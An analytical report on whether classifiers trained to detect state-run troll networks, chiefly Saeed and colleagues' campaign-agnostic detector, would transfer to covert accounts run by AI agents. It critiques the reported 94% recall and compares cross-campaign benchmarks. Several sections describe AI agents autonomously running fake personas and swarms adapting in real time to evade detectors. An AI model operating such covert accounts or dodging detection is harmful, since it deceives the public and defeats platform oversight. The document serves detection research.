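# Campaign-agnostic detection of troll networks and its use against covert AI-operated accounts

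## Fake account networks, AI-run accounts and the question of transfer

Governments and private firms run networks of fake accounts on social media to push a message while hiding who is behind it. Platforms and academic researchers look for these accounts with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell one kind of account from another. Most of these classifiers learn from a single influence campaign. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2024) presents a campaign-agnostic detector, a classifier designed to identify accounts from campaigns absent from its training data. It targets troll accounts, which people often control by hand. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own, opened fake accounts,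 posted from them and coordinated the messages with minimal human involvement. The question of transfer is whether a detector that works across human-run campaigns would also catch these AI-run accounts while their operators keep changing tactics.

### Operators, campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

An operator is the person, firm or state body that controls a set of accounts. A campaign is a set of accounts that a platform or a group of researchers has labelled as used by one operator over a period for one purpose. Outsiders rarely see an operator's plans, so these labels reflect what investigators managed to link, and when. In the Twitter archive that Saeed and colleagues used, five separate campaigns are labelled Iran, each dated by the month in which Twitter detected it. A campaign missing from a detector's training data may well come from an operator whose other campaigns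 the detector was trained on.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls what these networks do coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines it as networks of accounts, Pages and other assets "working together to mislead people using false identities". The company enforces the rule on behaviour alone, whatever the accounts post and whether they are foreign or domestic. Even a few fake accounts can therefore break the rule by sharing accurate news. One Russian-run network that Meta removed had promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles. Sincere supporters who post the same slogan under their own names do not break the rule, however many there are. The definition does not mention AI, so it covers networks of AI agents as well as human trolls.

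Meta's wording has changed over the years. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) described accounts and Pages working together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing, and said the company would remove both fake accounts and authentic accounts directly involved in a domestic campaign. According to the change log of Meta's current rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, an earlier version required that inauthentic accounts be central to the operation and that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped the condition about public debate and now requires false identities instead of inauthentic accounts.

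These details affect a classifier through its labels. If researchers label an account as fake because a platform removed it along with its network, the training set can include real people's accounts. It also reflects whichever definition the platform used that year.

### Who writes and who decides

Accounts in these networks differ in who writes the posts and who decides when to post, whom to answer and what to repost. A scripted bot repeats actions that someone set in advance, while a human troll writes the posts and makes these decisions in real time. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) calls this distinction between bots and trolls foundational in the research literature. For years it was enough to classify these accounts.

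A person can control an account while a language model writes its content. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used the chatbot Claude to produce articles in bulk. The same division of labour can work across many accounts at once. The simulation study *IO Factory* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which human accounts distribute AI content that someone has shaped centrally. When an AI agent runs the account, it makes the decisions as well as writing the content.

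Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, arrange the possibilities on a ladder of four levels:

- **AI-assisted content production:** people use models to write, translate or vary messages.
- **Coordinated synthetic personas:** many accounts keep distinct identities, but people still direct most of what they do.
- **Adaptive multi-agent campaigning:** agents respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate across accounts under reduced supervision.
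- **Goal-revising swarms:** agents also rewrite the campaign's intermediate objectives. The paper treats this level as speculative.

The ladder separates coordination from autonomy, which are easy to confuse. A set of synthetic accounts that reposts central messages on a fixed schedule is coordinated and automated, but it is not a swarm because nothing in it adapts. Accounts that an AI system itself runs appear at the level of adaptive campaigning and above, although a single account can fit that description without being part of a swarm.

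It is uncertain how many such accounts exist, and the sources differ somewhat. The press has reported agent-run campaigns, but Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence in October 2026 of fully autonomous swarms working at scale, and they expect mixed human and AI operations to come first. Meta found some form of generative AI in every network it described that August, but had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively. The contractor Two Six Technologies studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Its post *More sophistication, less slop* concludes that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content and probably not to generate new accounts. These findings are compatible if agent-run campaigns are real, recent and few. That would also explain the appeal of transfer, because human-run campaigns have left years of labelled examples, while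 a classifier for agent-run accounts would have very little training data.

### Hard cases for the definition

A covert AI-operated account is presented as a person's, but an AI system controls its posts and other actions with little or no human input. Several ordinary situations are hard to classify under this definition.

A person who drafts every post with a chatbot still picks the subject, chooses whom to answer and decides whether to post, so the account falls outside the definition. The Business and Professions Code of California (2024) probably leaves this account out as well, because it defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. A law could draw the line elsewhere. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which stalled in committee in August 2025, would have extended the term to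 automated accounts whose posts are outputs of generative AI, provided a reasonable person could take the account for a human being. Whether that wording would cover the chatbot user depends on whether an account counts as automated when a person publishes each post. For detection, it is practical to classify accounts by who makes the decisions rather than by what writes the posts, because a measure of writing style picks up the model behind this account, while a measure of its active hours picks up the person.

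A disclosed personal agent, which posts for its owner under a clear AI label, does not meet the definition because it is not covert. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, place such agents in a grey area with possible benefits, since they might help people who lack time or fluency in a language to take part in civic life. The same software may run both disclosed and covert accounts, so their behaviour could look much alike, and a detector that measures only behaviour could not tell them apart. Without the label, an agent that passes for its owner does meet the definition, even if the owner is a real person with one account and no campaign. An account can therefore be covert and AI-operated without taking part in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, whereas the argument for transfer concerns accounts that belong to a campaign.

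The hardest case is an AI agent that needs a person to approve each post. An editor who rejects half the drafts and rewrites the rest is deciding what the account says, but if someone clicks through three hundred drafts in a morning, "little or no human input" is a fairly good description. A reasonable test is how much the account's output would change if the approver left. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, though the approver's working hours might show in the posting times. Anyone who labels accounts for a training set needs a rule for this case, and two careful teams could choose different ones.

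### Three kinds of change between campaigns

"Operators change their tactics" can mean several things, and they make different trouble for a detector.

An account with an existing history may behave differently after its operator repurposes it or a new owner buys it. Any measurement over the account's whole life then mixes the old use with the new. Cyber Security News, reporting on the Two Six Technologies research, wrote that Russian and Chinese actors repurpose older accounts for new campaigns instead of creating accounts through agents. Such accounts may also be for sale. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that the makers were probably storing them as pre-aged stock. Meta filed the case under fraud, so any link to influence campaigns is conjecture.

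Or the operator may start again with new accounts and new tactics. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that Meta calls the most persistent it tracks, had by late 2024 become a high-volume advertising operation that built no audience and spent little effort on personas. In 2026 the organisations behind it continued the advertising and added smaller campaigns that used invented local news brands, a fake opinion-research institute and at least one persona, a young woman in Berlin, that was probably AI-generated. Some habits survived, including the way the ads redirected readers from one web address to another, and a detector can use only these surviving habits to recognise the new accounts.

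The last possibility is that the accounts adapt during the campaign. Human operators do this too, but meetings and instructions slow them down. In a 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues include real-time adaptation to engagement, platform cues and human replies in their definition of a malicious swarm. They project that agents may run millions of small experiments and spread the winning variants at machine speed. A pattern that a detector learned on Monday may then have changed by Thursday, even though the accounts, operator and purpose are the same.

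Researchers usually measure transfer by training a classifier on one or more campaigns and testing it on held-out campaigns. This cross-campaign test imitates the arrival of new accounts, sometimes under a new operator. It imitates the repurposing of existing accounts less well when each account in the data is labeled with only one campaign. It cannot show how operators would adapt to the detector, because the archived accounts stopped posting before the detector existed.

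### Features, classifiers and error counts

A feature is a number computed from an account's record, such as its age in days or the share of its posts that repeat someone else's. Features of the same kind form a family, such as profile data, timing, writing style or posting software. A classifier learns which combinations of features go with which label from accounts whose labels are known, then scores new accounts. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold and flags the accounts that score above it, and a lower threshold catches more of the target accounts but also flags more innocent people.

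The table uses invented counts for a detector that screens 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate accounts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of targets that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are targets, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. Slightly more than half of the flags are therefore wrong, despite the high recall and low false positive rate.

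The reason is the base rate, the share of targets in the population, which is 1% in the table. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row, so they can stay the same when the mix of accounts changes, but precision depends on both rows. If the same detector screened 100 targets and 100 legitimate accounts, it would flag 90 targets and one legitimate account, and its precision would be about 99%.

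### The argument for transfer

Pieces of the case for transfer turn up in separate places. Meta holds that behavioural and technical signals are difficult to mask entirely, even with AI. Schneider and colleagues argue that patterns of action are much harder to disguise than content. Put together as one argument, the case needs five premises:

1. Campaigns of unrelated operators share measurable traits.
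2. The traits come from the work of running many accounts for a purpose, so they outlast a change of topic or tactics.
3. Operators produce AI-run accounts under the same constraints.
4. Removing the traits costs operators more than it gains them.
5. The traits are rare enough among legitimate accounts for most flags to be right.

If all five hold, a detector trained on known campaigns should find covert AI-operated accounts in campaigns outside its training data, and most of the accounts it flags should in fact be covert and AI-operated.

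The first two premises apply to human-run campaigns as much as to any other. Shared traits alone would not be enough, because unrelated operators might share them by accident. If they all happened to buy the same posting software, for example, any trait it produced would disappear when they stopped using it. Premise 2 therefore ties the traits to the job itself, which is to push a message through many accounts to an audience that is active at certain hours, on a platform with its own rules.

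Premise 3 introduces AI, and it depends on which constraints leave the traces. An operator of human trolls pays wages and fills shifts. An operator of AI agents pays for computing and has no shifts to fill, but still needs accounts that survive on the platform and wants them to serve one purpose. Agents should therefore show the same measurable traits if these come from the shared purpose and the platform, but traits that come from wages and shifts are specific to the human workforce.

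Premise 4 is about incentives. An operator can make any account look ordinary by having it do nothing for the campaign, so disguise reduces influence as well as requiring money and labour. In the 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues set technical defences the modest goal of making attacks more complex and expensive. They expect attackers to adapt, for instance by training swarms to mimic the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. How much an operator who already has capable agents would have to spend or give up for that mimicry is an empirical question. The premise also has to hold for adjustments made during a campaign, when an agent might drop a trait without anyone having decided that it should.

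The last premise concerns the other accounts on the platform. Volunteers in an election week post in bursts and repeat each other, and a disclosed agent may behave much like a covert one. "Most flags" means a precision above one half. The detector in the table, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, falls just short of that.

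## A detector built to work on campaigns it has never seen

A detector trained and tested on a single campaign can score well by learning that campaign's topic, language or year, none of which helps it detect the next operator. Saeed and colleagues built their system to avoid such biases, but calling it "campaign-agnostic" is a slight overstatement. It still needs labelled trolls to learn from, and the researchers chose its features after studying all 19 campaigns in their data, including those later held out from training as test cases. Studying the test campaigns beforehand probably flatters the results only a little, since 37 of the 45 features come from earlier research on fake accounts.

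### Seven traits in nineteen campaigns

The 19 campaigns come from Twitter's public archive of accounts that it removed and attributed to states. Their detection dates fall between October 2018 and November 2019. Iran, China, Russia and Venezuela account for 14 of the campaigns. The smallest has four accounts and the largest, from Saudi Arabia, has 5,929.

Saeed and colleagues list seven traits that recur across these campaigns, four of which concern the software used to post. Every tweet carried a source field, which named the application that sent it. Seven scheduling services, including Hootsuite and TweetDeck, sent 15.6 million of the tweets, and the average campaign sent 30% of its tweets through them. Some accounts posted through applications whose names imitated those of official ones. The most common imitation, "Twitter for Android" with an extra space before the last word, sent 106,636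 tweets. Troll accounts also used more applications, up to 115 for a single account, compared with at most 16 among ordinary users. Several campaigns used the same unusual applications in the same years.

The remaining traits concern content. Campaigns retweeted (reposted other people's messages) heavily, and in one campaign retweets made up 78% of the total. Accounts in six campaigns posted the same sentimental advice word for word, perhaps to look harmless. Some campaigns also pushed the same agenda at the same time. The example is three Iranian campaigns that posted identical messages, mostly about Shia Islam, but it may be weaker than it looks. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) concluded from the platform's documentation that three of its Iranian releases could count as one campaign. If these are the same three, one operator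 was repeating its own messages.

### From traits to 45 features

Much of this material is hard to turn into a number for each account. Saeed and colleagues settled on four families of features:

- **Profile (10 features):** the account's age, language, follower counts and number of tweets, the length and language of its description, and a few averages over its tweets.
- **Timing (24):** the share of tweets in each hour of the day.
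- **Writing style (8):** measures such as word length, punctuation and a readability score.
- **Posting software (3):** the number of applications, the share of messages from well-known official ones, and the share from applications with suspicious names.

Four of the seven traits (scheduling, imitation applications, the range of applications and retweeting) have a fairly direct counterpart among the 45 features, but copied advice, shared agendas and simultaneous use of an application do not. Each feature describes a single account, so none records whether two accounts posted the same text. The cross-campaign results are therefore evidence about the 45 features and only partly about the seven traits.

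The profile family also includes the share of an account's tweets that are retweets and the average number of times it tags other users per tweet. These two features describe behaviour rather than the profile itself, and they were the model's two best predictors.

### Results within a campaign

The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes/no tests to the features. Saeed and colleagues trained it on 500 accounts from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that targeted the 2016 US election, and 500 ordinary accounts. They repeated this with 500 accounts from an Iranian campaign and averaged the two results. The ordinary accounts came from a feed that contained a random 1% of public tweets.

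In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate until every part has served as the test. The usual summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The random forest reached 97.8%. A linear support vector machine, a simpler model that in effect draws one flat boundary between the two groups, reached 97.6%, so the task did not need much sophistication. The researchers also ran each family alone:

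| Features used | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Timing | 92.9% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| Writing style | 90.0% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| Posting software | 71.1% | 57.2% | 64.2% |
| All four families | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.8% |

Profile features alone come within 1.5 points of the full system. Posting-software features perform worst on their own, even though they supplied the most striking traits. However, Saeed and colleagues found through manual inspection that they catch some accounts that the other groups of features misclassify.

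These scores are better read as a ranking than as exact values. With equal numbers of trolls and ordinary accounts, a recall of 71.1% and a precision of 57.2% would give an accuracy of about 59%, but the reported accuracy for posting software is 76.7%. Unequal groups or the way the researchers averaged the scores might explain the gap.

A further test used 33 accounts from a Venezuelan campaign and 500 ordinary accounts, to imitate a population in which trolls are the minority. The reported recall of 99.6% cannot cover only the 33 troll accounts, because missing one would lower it to 97.0%. The figure presumably averages over both groups, but a model that called every account ordinary would be right 93.8% of the time, so the test adds little to the case for the detector.

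### The cross-campaign test

Saeed and colleagues then trained the model on each campaign in turn and ran it on the accounts from all the others. Training on the IRA campaign gave the best result, with the model flagging 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or about 94%. The researchers also ran each version on 629 ordinary accounts held out of training. The IRA version wrongly flagged 11 of them, about 1.75%. No other version flagged more, and most flagged none.

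That is a strong result on this data, and it is hard to explain by a common operator. Only two of the other 18 campaigns are labelled Russian, with 420 accounts between them, so the model cannot have reached 94% by recognising other Russian accounts. This supports the first premise of the argument for transfer, that campaigns run by unrelated operators share measurable traits. Campaigns also have distinctive traits. Using broadly similar features, Cyber Science Lab's *TrollSleuth*, a model that identifies which state sponsors a troll account, reached an F1 of 95.48% across four campaigns.

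However, the 94% comes from the best training run, and someone who had to choose a training campaign in advance could not count on matching it. Nor could they rely on size to choose, because the Saudi campaign and the largest Chinese and Emirati campaigns have more accounts than the IRA campaign, but training on them did not produce a better model.

The model performed badly when trained on very small campaigns. The researchers' example is a Russian campaign from June 2019, which has four accounts in their table and three in their text. They attribute the poor result to the lack of examples. That is surely part of the cause, but the ratio of trolls to ordinary accounts may also matter, because every run seems to have used the same 500 ordinary accounts. Training on four trolls and 500 ordinary accounts pushes a model towards flagging almost nobody, so a false positive rate of zero there doesn't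 show that the model works well. The IRA's 3,613 accounts outnumber the ordinary ones by roughly seven to one, which pushes the model towards flagging more accounts. Some of the 94% may come from that imbalance, which would also fit with the IRA version raising the most false alarms. A run with equal groups could separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of examples.

The researchers call 1.75% an upper bound, but it is only the highest rate they observed. A standard 95% interval for 11 out of 629 runs from about 0.9% to 3.1%, and any rate in that range can produce mostly false alarms if trolls are rare enough.

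### What the 94% is a share of

The 94% recall figure pools accounts from all the test campaigns, so large campaigns dominate it. The model missed 1,420 accounts, more than the 1,043 in the seven smallest test campaigns combined, so it could have missed every account in those seven and still scored 94%. Nothing suggests that it did, but Saeed and colleagues report results by training campaign, not by test campaign. For detecting a new operator, recall on a typical campaign matters more than recall on pooled accounts, and the 94% figure doesn't measure it.

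The account totals are also slightly inconsistent. The table of campaigns adds up to 30,478 accounts, or 26,865 without the IRA, but the test covers 25,667. The other 1,198 may have had too few tweets for the features to work. If the model had missed all of them, recall would be about 90%.

There is a larger mismatch between the table's 30,478 troll accounts and the text, which describes almost 80,000 accounts, more than 200 million tweets and nine terabytes of media. Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* (2021) gives the same tweet and media figures for the whole archive, which then held 37 datasets. The text may therefore describe the archive, and the table the part that the researchers used. Their average of 2,483 tweets per troll account supports this reading, because it implies about 199 million tweets for 80,000 accounts but only 76 million for 30,478.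 The 94% is unaffected because it rests on the smaller set, but the published averages for trolls may describe a different population from the one in the test.

Twitter had already caught every account in the set, whatever its exact makeup. François and douek (2021) explain that the archive includes an operation only if Twitter could reliably attribute it to a state (*The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). It leaves out similar campaigns by private groups and any that Twitter overlooked or handled as ordinary spam. The attributions can also be wrong. Twitter first tied 228 accounts to Russia and later decided they were more likely Venezuelan.

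The 94% recall covers only accounts that Twitter had found and chosen to publish. It excludes the accounts Twitter missed, which may well be the ones that behave most like ordinary people. If Twitter's investigators relied on signals that overlap with the 45 features, the model may also be reproducing their choices. Recall among all state-run trolls is therefore probably below 94%, but nobody can calculate the difference from the archive.

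The Saudi campaign supplies more than a fifth of the accounts available for the test, so the way its accounts were selected can matter a great deal. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* traces the wider network of 88,000 accounts to Smaat, a digital marketing company. According to Twitter's *New disclosures to our archive of state-backed information operations*, the 5,929 published accounts include a random sample of the network's fake and spammy accounts. Twitter did not publish the whole network, partly to protect people whose accounts Smaat's network might have hijacked. A hijacked account has a real person's history and should be harder to recognise, so leaving such accounts out probably raises the score.

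The German broadcaster DW reports in *Twitter cuts some 6,000 Saudi-linked accounts* that many of the accounts used third-party software to post non-political material in bulk, including weather updates, apparently to bury the political messages. That matches two of the seven traits, reliance on outside software and harmless filler. It also resembles commercial spam, and a model that is good at finding a marketing company's spam accounts may be worse at finding a careful troll who writes each post by hand.

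### The ordinary accounts

The 94% is the share of trolls the model flags, but it also depends on the ordinary accounts in the training data, because the model learns to separate the two groups. If those accounts look very different from trolls, the model can flag nearly every troll and few ordinary users. With ordinary accounts that look more like trolls, it would have to miss more trolls or flag more ordinary users.

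The study used 500 accounts from the 1% feed to represent all Twitter users who were not trolls. English was the account language for 26.7% of these accounts, compared with about 63% of the trolls. The model has one feature for account language and another for the language of the description. Some of the style features may also track language, since the readability score is a formula for English text. A model could therefore identify some trolls by treating English-language accounts as more suspicious. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that the share of English-speaking accounts in their campaigns ranges from almost none to almost all. That variation offers some protection, but the pooled result doesn't show how well the model did on campaigns with little English.

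The feed may have introduced a bias toward accounts that tweet often. It samples tweets, so an account that tweets ten times as often is about ten times as likely to appear. The ordinary users average 5,433 tweets, more than twice the figure for trolls, and that gap is among the largest in the study. Some of that difference may reflect how the researchers found the ordinary accounts rather than how trolls behave.

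Research on Twitter bots shows that a detector can score well on one dataset and fail on another. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined bot-detection datasets on which complex models often had nearly perfect scores. For one popular dataset, a single yes/no question was enough for 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters. When Hays and colleagues trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another, most did no better than guessing. The exceptions tended to involve datasets that shared accounts or came from the same research group.

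This cross-campaign test may not expose a shortcut of this kind, as such a test normally would, because all the trolls come from Twitter's archive and all the ordinary accounts from the 1% feed. Any difference between the two collections would recur in all 18 test campaigns and in the 629 extra ordinary accounts. The model could score highly by detecting that difference, even if the campaigns had little else in common. There is no proof that this happened, but of all the objections to the 94% figure, this one could lower it the most.

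A fairer comparison would use people who were discussing the same subjects as the trolls, and the detector behind the 94% result has not been tested that way. Seckin and colleagues built such control groups for 26 campaigns by finding accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates, about 303,000 accounts in all. Picking out a troll among people arguing about the same election is closer to what a platform has to do. The way they collected the data also causes problems. They gathered at most 100 posts from a control account on a given date, while a troll's record can span years, and a popular hashtag may bring in spammers whom the dataset labels as ordinary. Even so, matching by hashtag removes much of the difference in topic between trolls and controls, and probably much of the difference in language.

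### Retweets and mentions

The figures for the two best predictors are both puzzling. Saeed and colleagues present heavy retweeting, one of the two, as a troll trait, but in their comparison of individual accounts, retweets average 16% of a troll's tweets and 31% of an ordinary user's.

Both statements can be true if a few busy accounts do most of the retweeting, because the campaign's share weights every message equally, while the account average weights every account equally. Suppose one troll posts 10,000 tweets, 9,000 of them retweets, and nine others post 100 original tweets each. Retweets make up about 83% of the campaign's messages, but the average share per account is 9%.

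The classifier judges accounts, so the lower average is the relevant one. The researchers ranked the features by Gini importance, which measures how much a feature helps the trees separate the two groups but not in which direction. The model may well have learned that a low share of retweets is suspicious, the reverse of what the campaign-level trait suggests. The 94% figure would still stand, but the explanation for it would be weaker, because a model that succeeds because many trolls rarely retweet is not evidence that amplifying other people's messages gives campaigns away.

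Trolls average 9.06 mentions per tweet and ordinary users 0.63, by far the clearest separation in the comparison. But the average troll tweet is only 86 characters and about 15 words long, and nine usernames would fill most or all of it. Either the feature counts something other than mentions in a single tweet, or the two data sources record mentions differently. If the sources differ, one of the model's best predictors would be an artefact of data collection, and the 94% would be too high.

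Most of the other differences in the comparison are small. For example, the average troll used 2.50 applications and the average ordinary user 2.26. All twelve differences are statistically significant, but with this many accounts even a slight difference can be. A significant difference between the averages does not mean that the feature can be used to distinguish individual trolls from ordinary users.

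### The search for new trolls

Saeed and colleagues also looked for trolls that Twitter had not disclosed. In tweets from 2017 they found 2,696 accounts that had posted at least once through the imitation "Twitter for Android", and the model flagged 116 of them. Nobody has confirmed that any of the 116 worked for a state, and the researchers say they have no definite proof.

The researchers offer case studies instead. Some flagged accounts had retweeted the same messages as known Iranian or Venezuelan campaigns, including a message in which Bashar al-Assad dismissed reports of a chemical attack. Others had posted the same words of advice in Spanish as a Venezuelan campaign. The model does not compare texts, so these matches are some separate evidence that it flagged the right accounts. But ordinary people also share political messages and inspirational quotes, and the researchers do not report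 how many of the 2,580 unflagged accounts had posted the same texts.

The words most typical of the flagged accounts are ambiguous too. The researchers suggest that Arabic words for God may be a sign that the accounts exploited religious feeling, but these words are common in everyday Arabic. The list also includes "followers", "unfollowers" and "stats", which seem to come from automatic posts by an app that tracks followers. "Igualdad" (equality) and "8m" fit International Women's Day on 8 March, so some of the 116 accounts may have belonged to sincere activists.

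The search also conflicts with the claim that only malicious actors used the imitation application. If that were true, all 2,696 accounts would be targets and the model would have found only 4.3% of them. It seems more likely that the application had many ordinary users, which would make it a much weaker sign of a troll than the researchers suggest. Their evidence for exclusive use comes largely from tweets sent in 2022 and a search of the app stores, but the campaigns used the application mainly between 2013 and 2015. It may have had plenty of ordinary users then and later disappeared. The search cannot confirm the 94%, because nobody knows how many of the 2,696 accounts were trolls.

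### The argument about evasion

Saeed and colleagues argue that their mix of features makes the system hard to evade. An operator who changes one habit still has the others, and each change makes the campaign harder to run or less effective. Staff who stopped using scheduling applications would have to send every message by hand, and if they retweeted less, their messages would reach fewer people. This is a specific case of the fourth premise, that operators lose more than they gain by removing the traits.

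The study does not test the argument. The researchers say they will show what happens when they remove a family of features, but they report how well each family works alone. Those results suggest that the detector could lose its timing, style or software features without much harm, since profile features alone do nearly as well. Having many features might still protect the detector if operators changed their profiles, but the study does not measure how well the other three families work together.

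The two examples are also weaker than they first appear. If the model treats a low share of retweets as suspicious, an operator who retweeted less would lose reach without evading the detector, because the accounts would look more like trolls. The scheduling example depends on the cost of human labour, much of which would disappear if an AI agent did the posting.

Saeed and colleagues expect campaigns to adapt, accept that new tactics may make the system less accurate, and recommend continuous monitoring and updates, partly because of language models. Their data predate the widespread use of ChatGPT, which they consider an advantage. That is true for human-run trolls, but it also means that the 94% figure was measured without any accounts run by present-day AI agents. Updating the system has also become harder for outsiders. Twitter ended free access to its data during the project, and the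 data service no longer shows which application sent a tweet, so researchers cannot calculate the three software features for new accounts.

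## How far detectors carry over to new campaigns and new operators

A detector that works on "unseen accounts" may have found a few more members of a network that investigators already knew, or it may have recognised an operator nobody had met before. Other teams have tested many cases in between. They are easier to compare on a ladder, which runs roughly from the smallest change between training and test to the largest:

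1. New accounts in a known campaign
2. A later month of that campaign
3. A new campaign by the same operator
4. A new operator
5. A new platform
6. A new kind of operator, such as one that runs AI agents in place of staff

The order is only approximate. A detector trained on Russian trolls on Twitter may well carry over more easily to Russian trolls on Reddit than to Honduran trolls on Twitter. The lower steps are also hard to tell apart because of how campaigns are labeled. Seckin and colleagues found that they could use the platform's documentation to merge nine of their 26 campaigns into four. A researcher who trains on one of the Chinese releases and tests on the other may only be testing on new accounts from a known campaign.

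### Following a known campaign

*TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) looked for more accounts from a campaign that was already known. It started from 335 Russian-sponsored accounts that Reddit had identified, searched 53,763 accounts that had interacted with them, and flagged 1,248. About 66% of the flagged accounts showed some separate sign of manipulation: Reddit had since suspended them, they had deleted some of their posts, or they were created on the same day as a known troll. Deleted posts are weak evidence, since many ordinary users delete posts too. Six of the system's nine features measure overlap with known trolls, such as the share of an account's comments that reply to one. Those six would be useless against a new operator, because none of its trolls would be known yet.

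*Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that judge posts rather than accounts, using only the content. It covered Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns on Twitter and a Russian campaign on Reddit, with about 8,000 troll accounts according to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*. The ordinary users were a mix of random accounts and accounts that followed at least five American politicians. For each campaign, the researchers trained and tested a new classifier every month on five prediction tasks, which included recognising posts by other accounts and posts from the following month. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2020) counted 463 tests and reported that the Venezuelan trolls were the easiest to detect.

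The 2020 paper's method can track a campaign only after someone has found it, because each monthly classifier learns from labelled posts by that same campaign. Princeton SPIA reports the researchers' caution that the method needs recent, already identified activity, and that the combination of features that marks a post as suspect changes over time and between campaigns. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, quote a similar warning from the 2020 paper that the distinguishing features are "quite dynamic" and should not be expected to catch "activity that is not yet known".

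Alizadeh and colleagues attribute their success to industrialised production, which leaves a distinctive signal in what the trolls post. This doesn't establish the second premise of the argument for transfer, that the traits come from the work and outlast a change of tactics, because the signal could change every month even if the production methods stayed the same. In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, Alizadeh, Buntain and Shapiro look forward to a "daily report" on campaigns for the public. An analyst with fresh labels can adapt to a changing signal, but a campaign-agnostic detector needs the signal itself to last.

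### Leaving out whole botnets

Research on bots offers a much harder test. For *LOBO* (Leave One Botnet Out), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) gathered 20 groups of bots with more than 1.5 million accounts in total. Their best classifier was about 98% accurate when trained on a mixture of all the groups. They then drew 500 accounts from each of the larger groups, so that none would dominate, removed one group from the training data and measured what share of that group the classifier still caught.

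The average was 57.5%, but results varied widely. The classifier caught 98% of a botnet that lured people to blacklisted websites, even though it had not trained on that botnet. It caught only 2.2%, 2.0% and 0.7% of three groups of spambots.

*LOBO* compares the 57.5% with 94.3% for a classifier that had also trained on the missing group. The second figure hardly varies between groups, so it may be the classifier's accuracy on all accounts, including humans, rather than its recall on that group. In a follow-up experiment that allows a fairer comparison, Echeverría and colleagues returned a few of the missing accounts to the training data and tested on the rest. Averaged over the 13 groups in their results, recall rose from about 58% with no examples to 83% with 32 and 92% with 256. With 32 examples, recall on one group of spambots rose from 0.8% to 94.9%, but recall on a group that pushed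 scam links was still 49%. Many gaps are therefore easy to close with a few dozen labelled accounts, but nobody has those on the first day of a new operator's campaign.

More variety in the training data does not necessarily help. Hays and colleagues trained a model on nine bot datasets and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been held out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62% on seven of the held-out datasets. It was 77% to 84% on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with datasets in the training pool. Even among bots of a single type, simple rules could identify which dataset an account came from, so a classifier could learn patterns created by the way the data was collected.

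A good score on familiar data also does not predict a good score on new data. *TwiBot-22* (2022) trained models on one Twitter community and tested them on another. One model beat a rival by 3.8 points on the full dataset but trailed it by 2.55 points in the transfer test. Methods that use the links between accounts did best.

### Leaving out whole countries

Bot groups vary widely, from fake followers to job-offer spam. State campaigns share a political purpose, so a detector ought to transfer more easily between them than between bot groups.

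In *IOHunter*, Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024) combined the text of posts with a network linking accounts with similar activity. They trained the system on campaigns from five countries and tested it on those from a sixth. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for trolls and legitimate users.

| Test country | Trained on that country | Trained on the other five |
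|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 99.1 | 91.0 |
| Cuba | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 98.8 | 83.9 |
| Russia | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Iran | 96.6 | 72.8 |
| China | 92.9 | 58.1 |
| Average | 96.4 | 79.3 |

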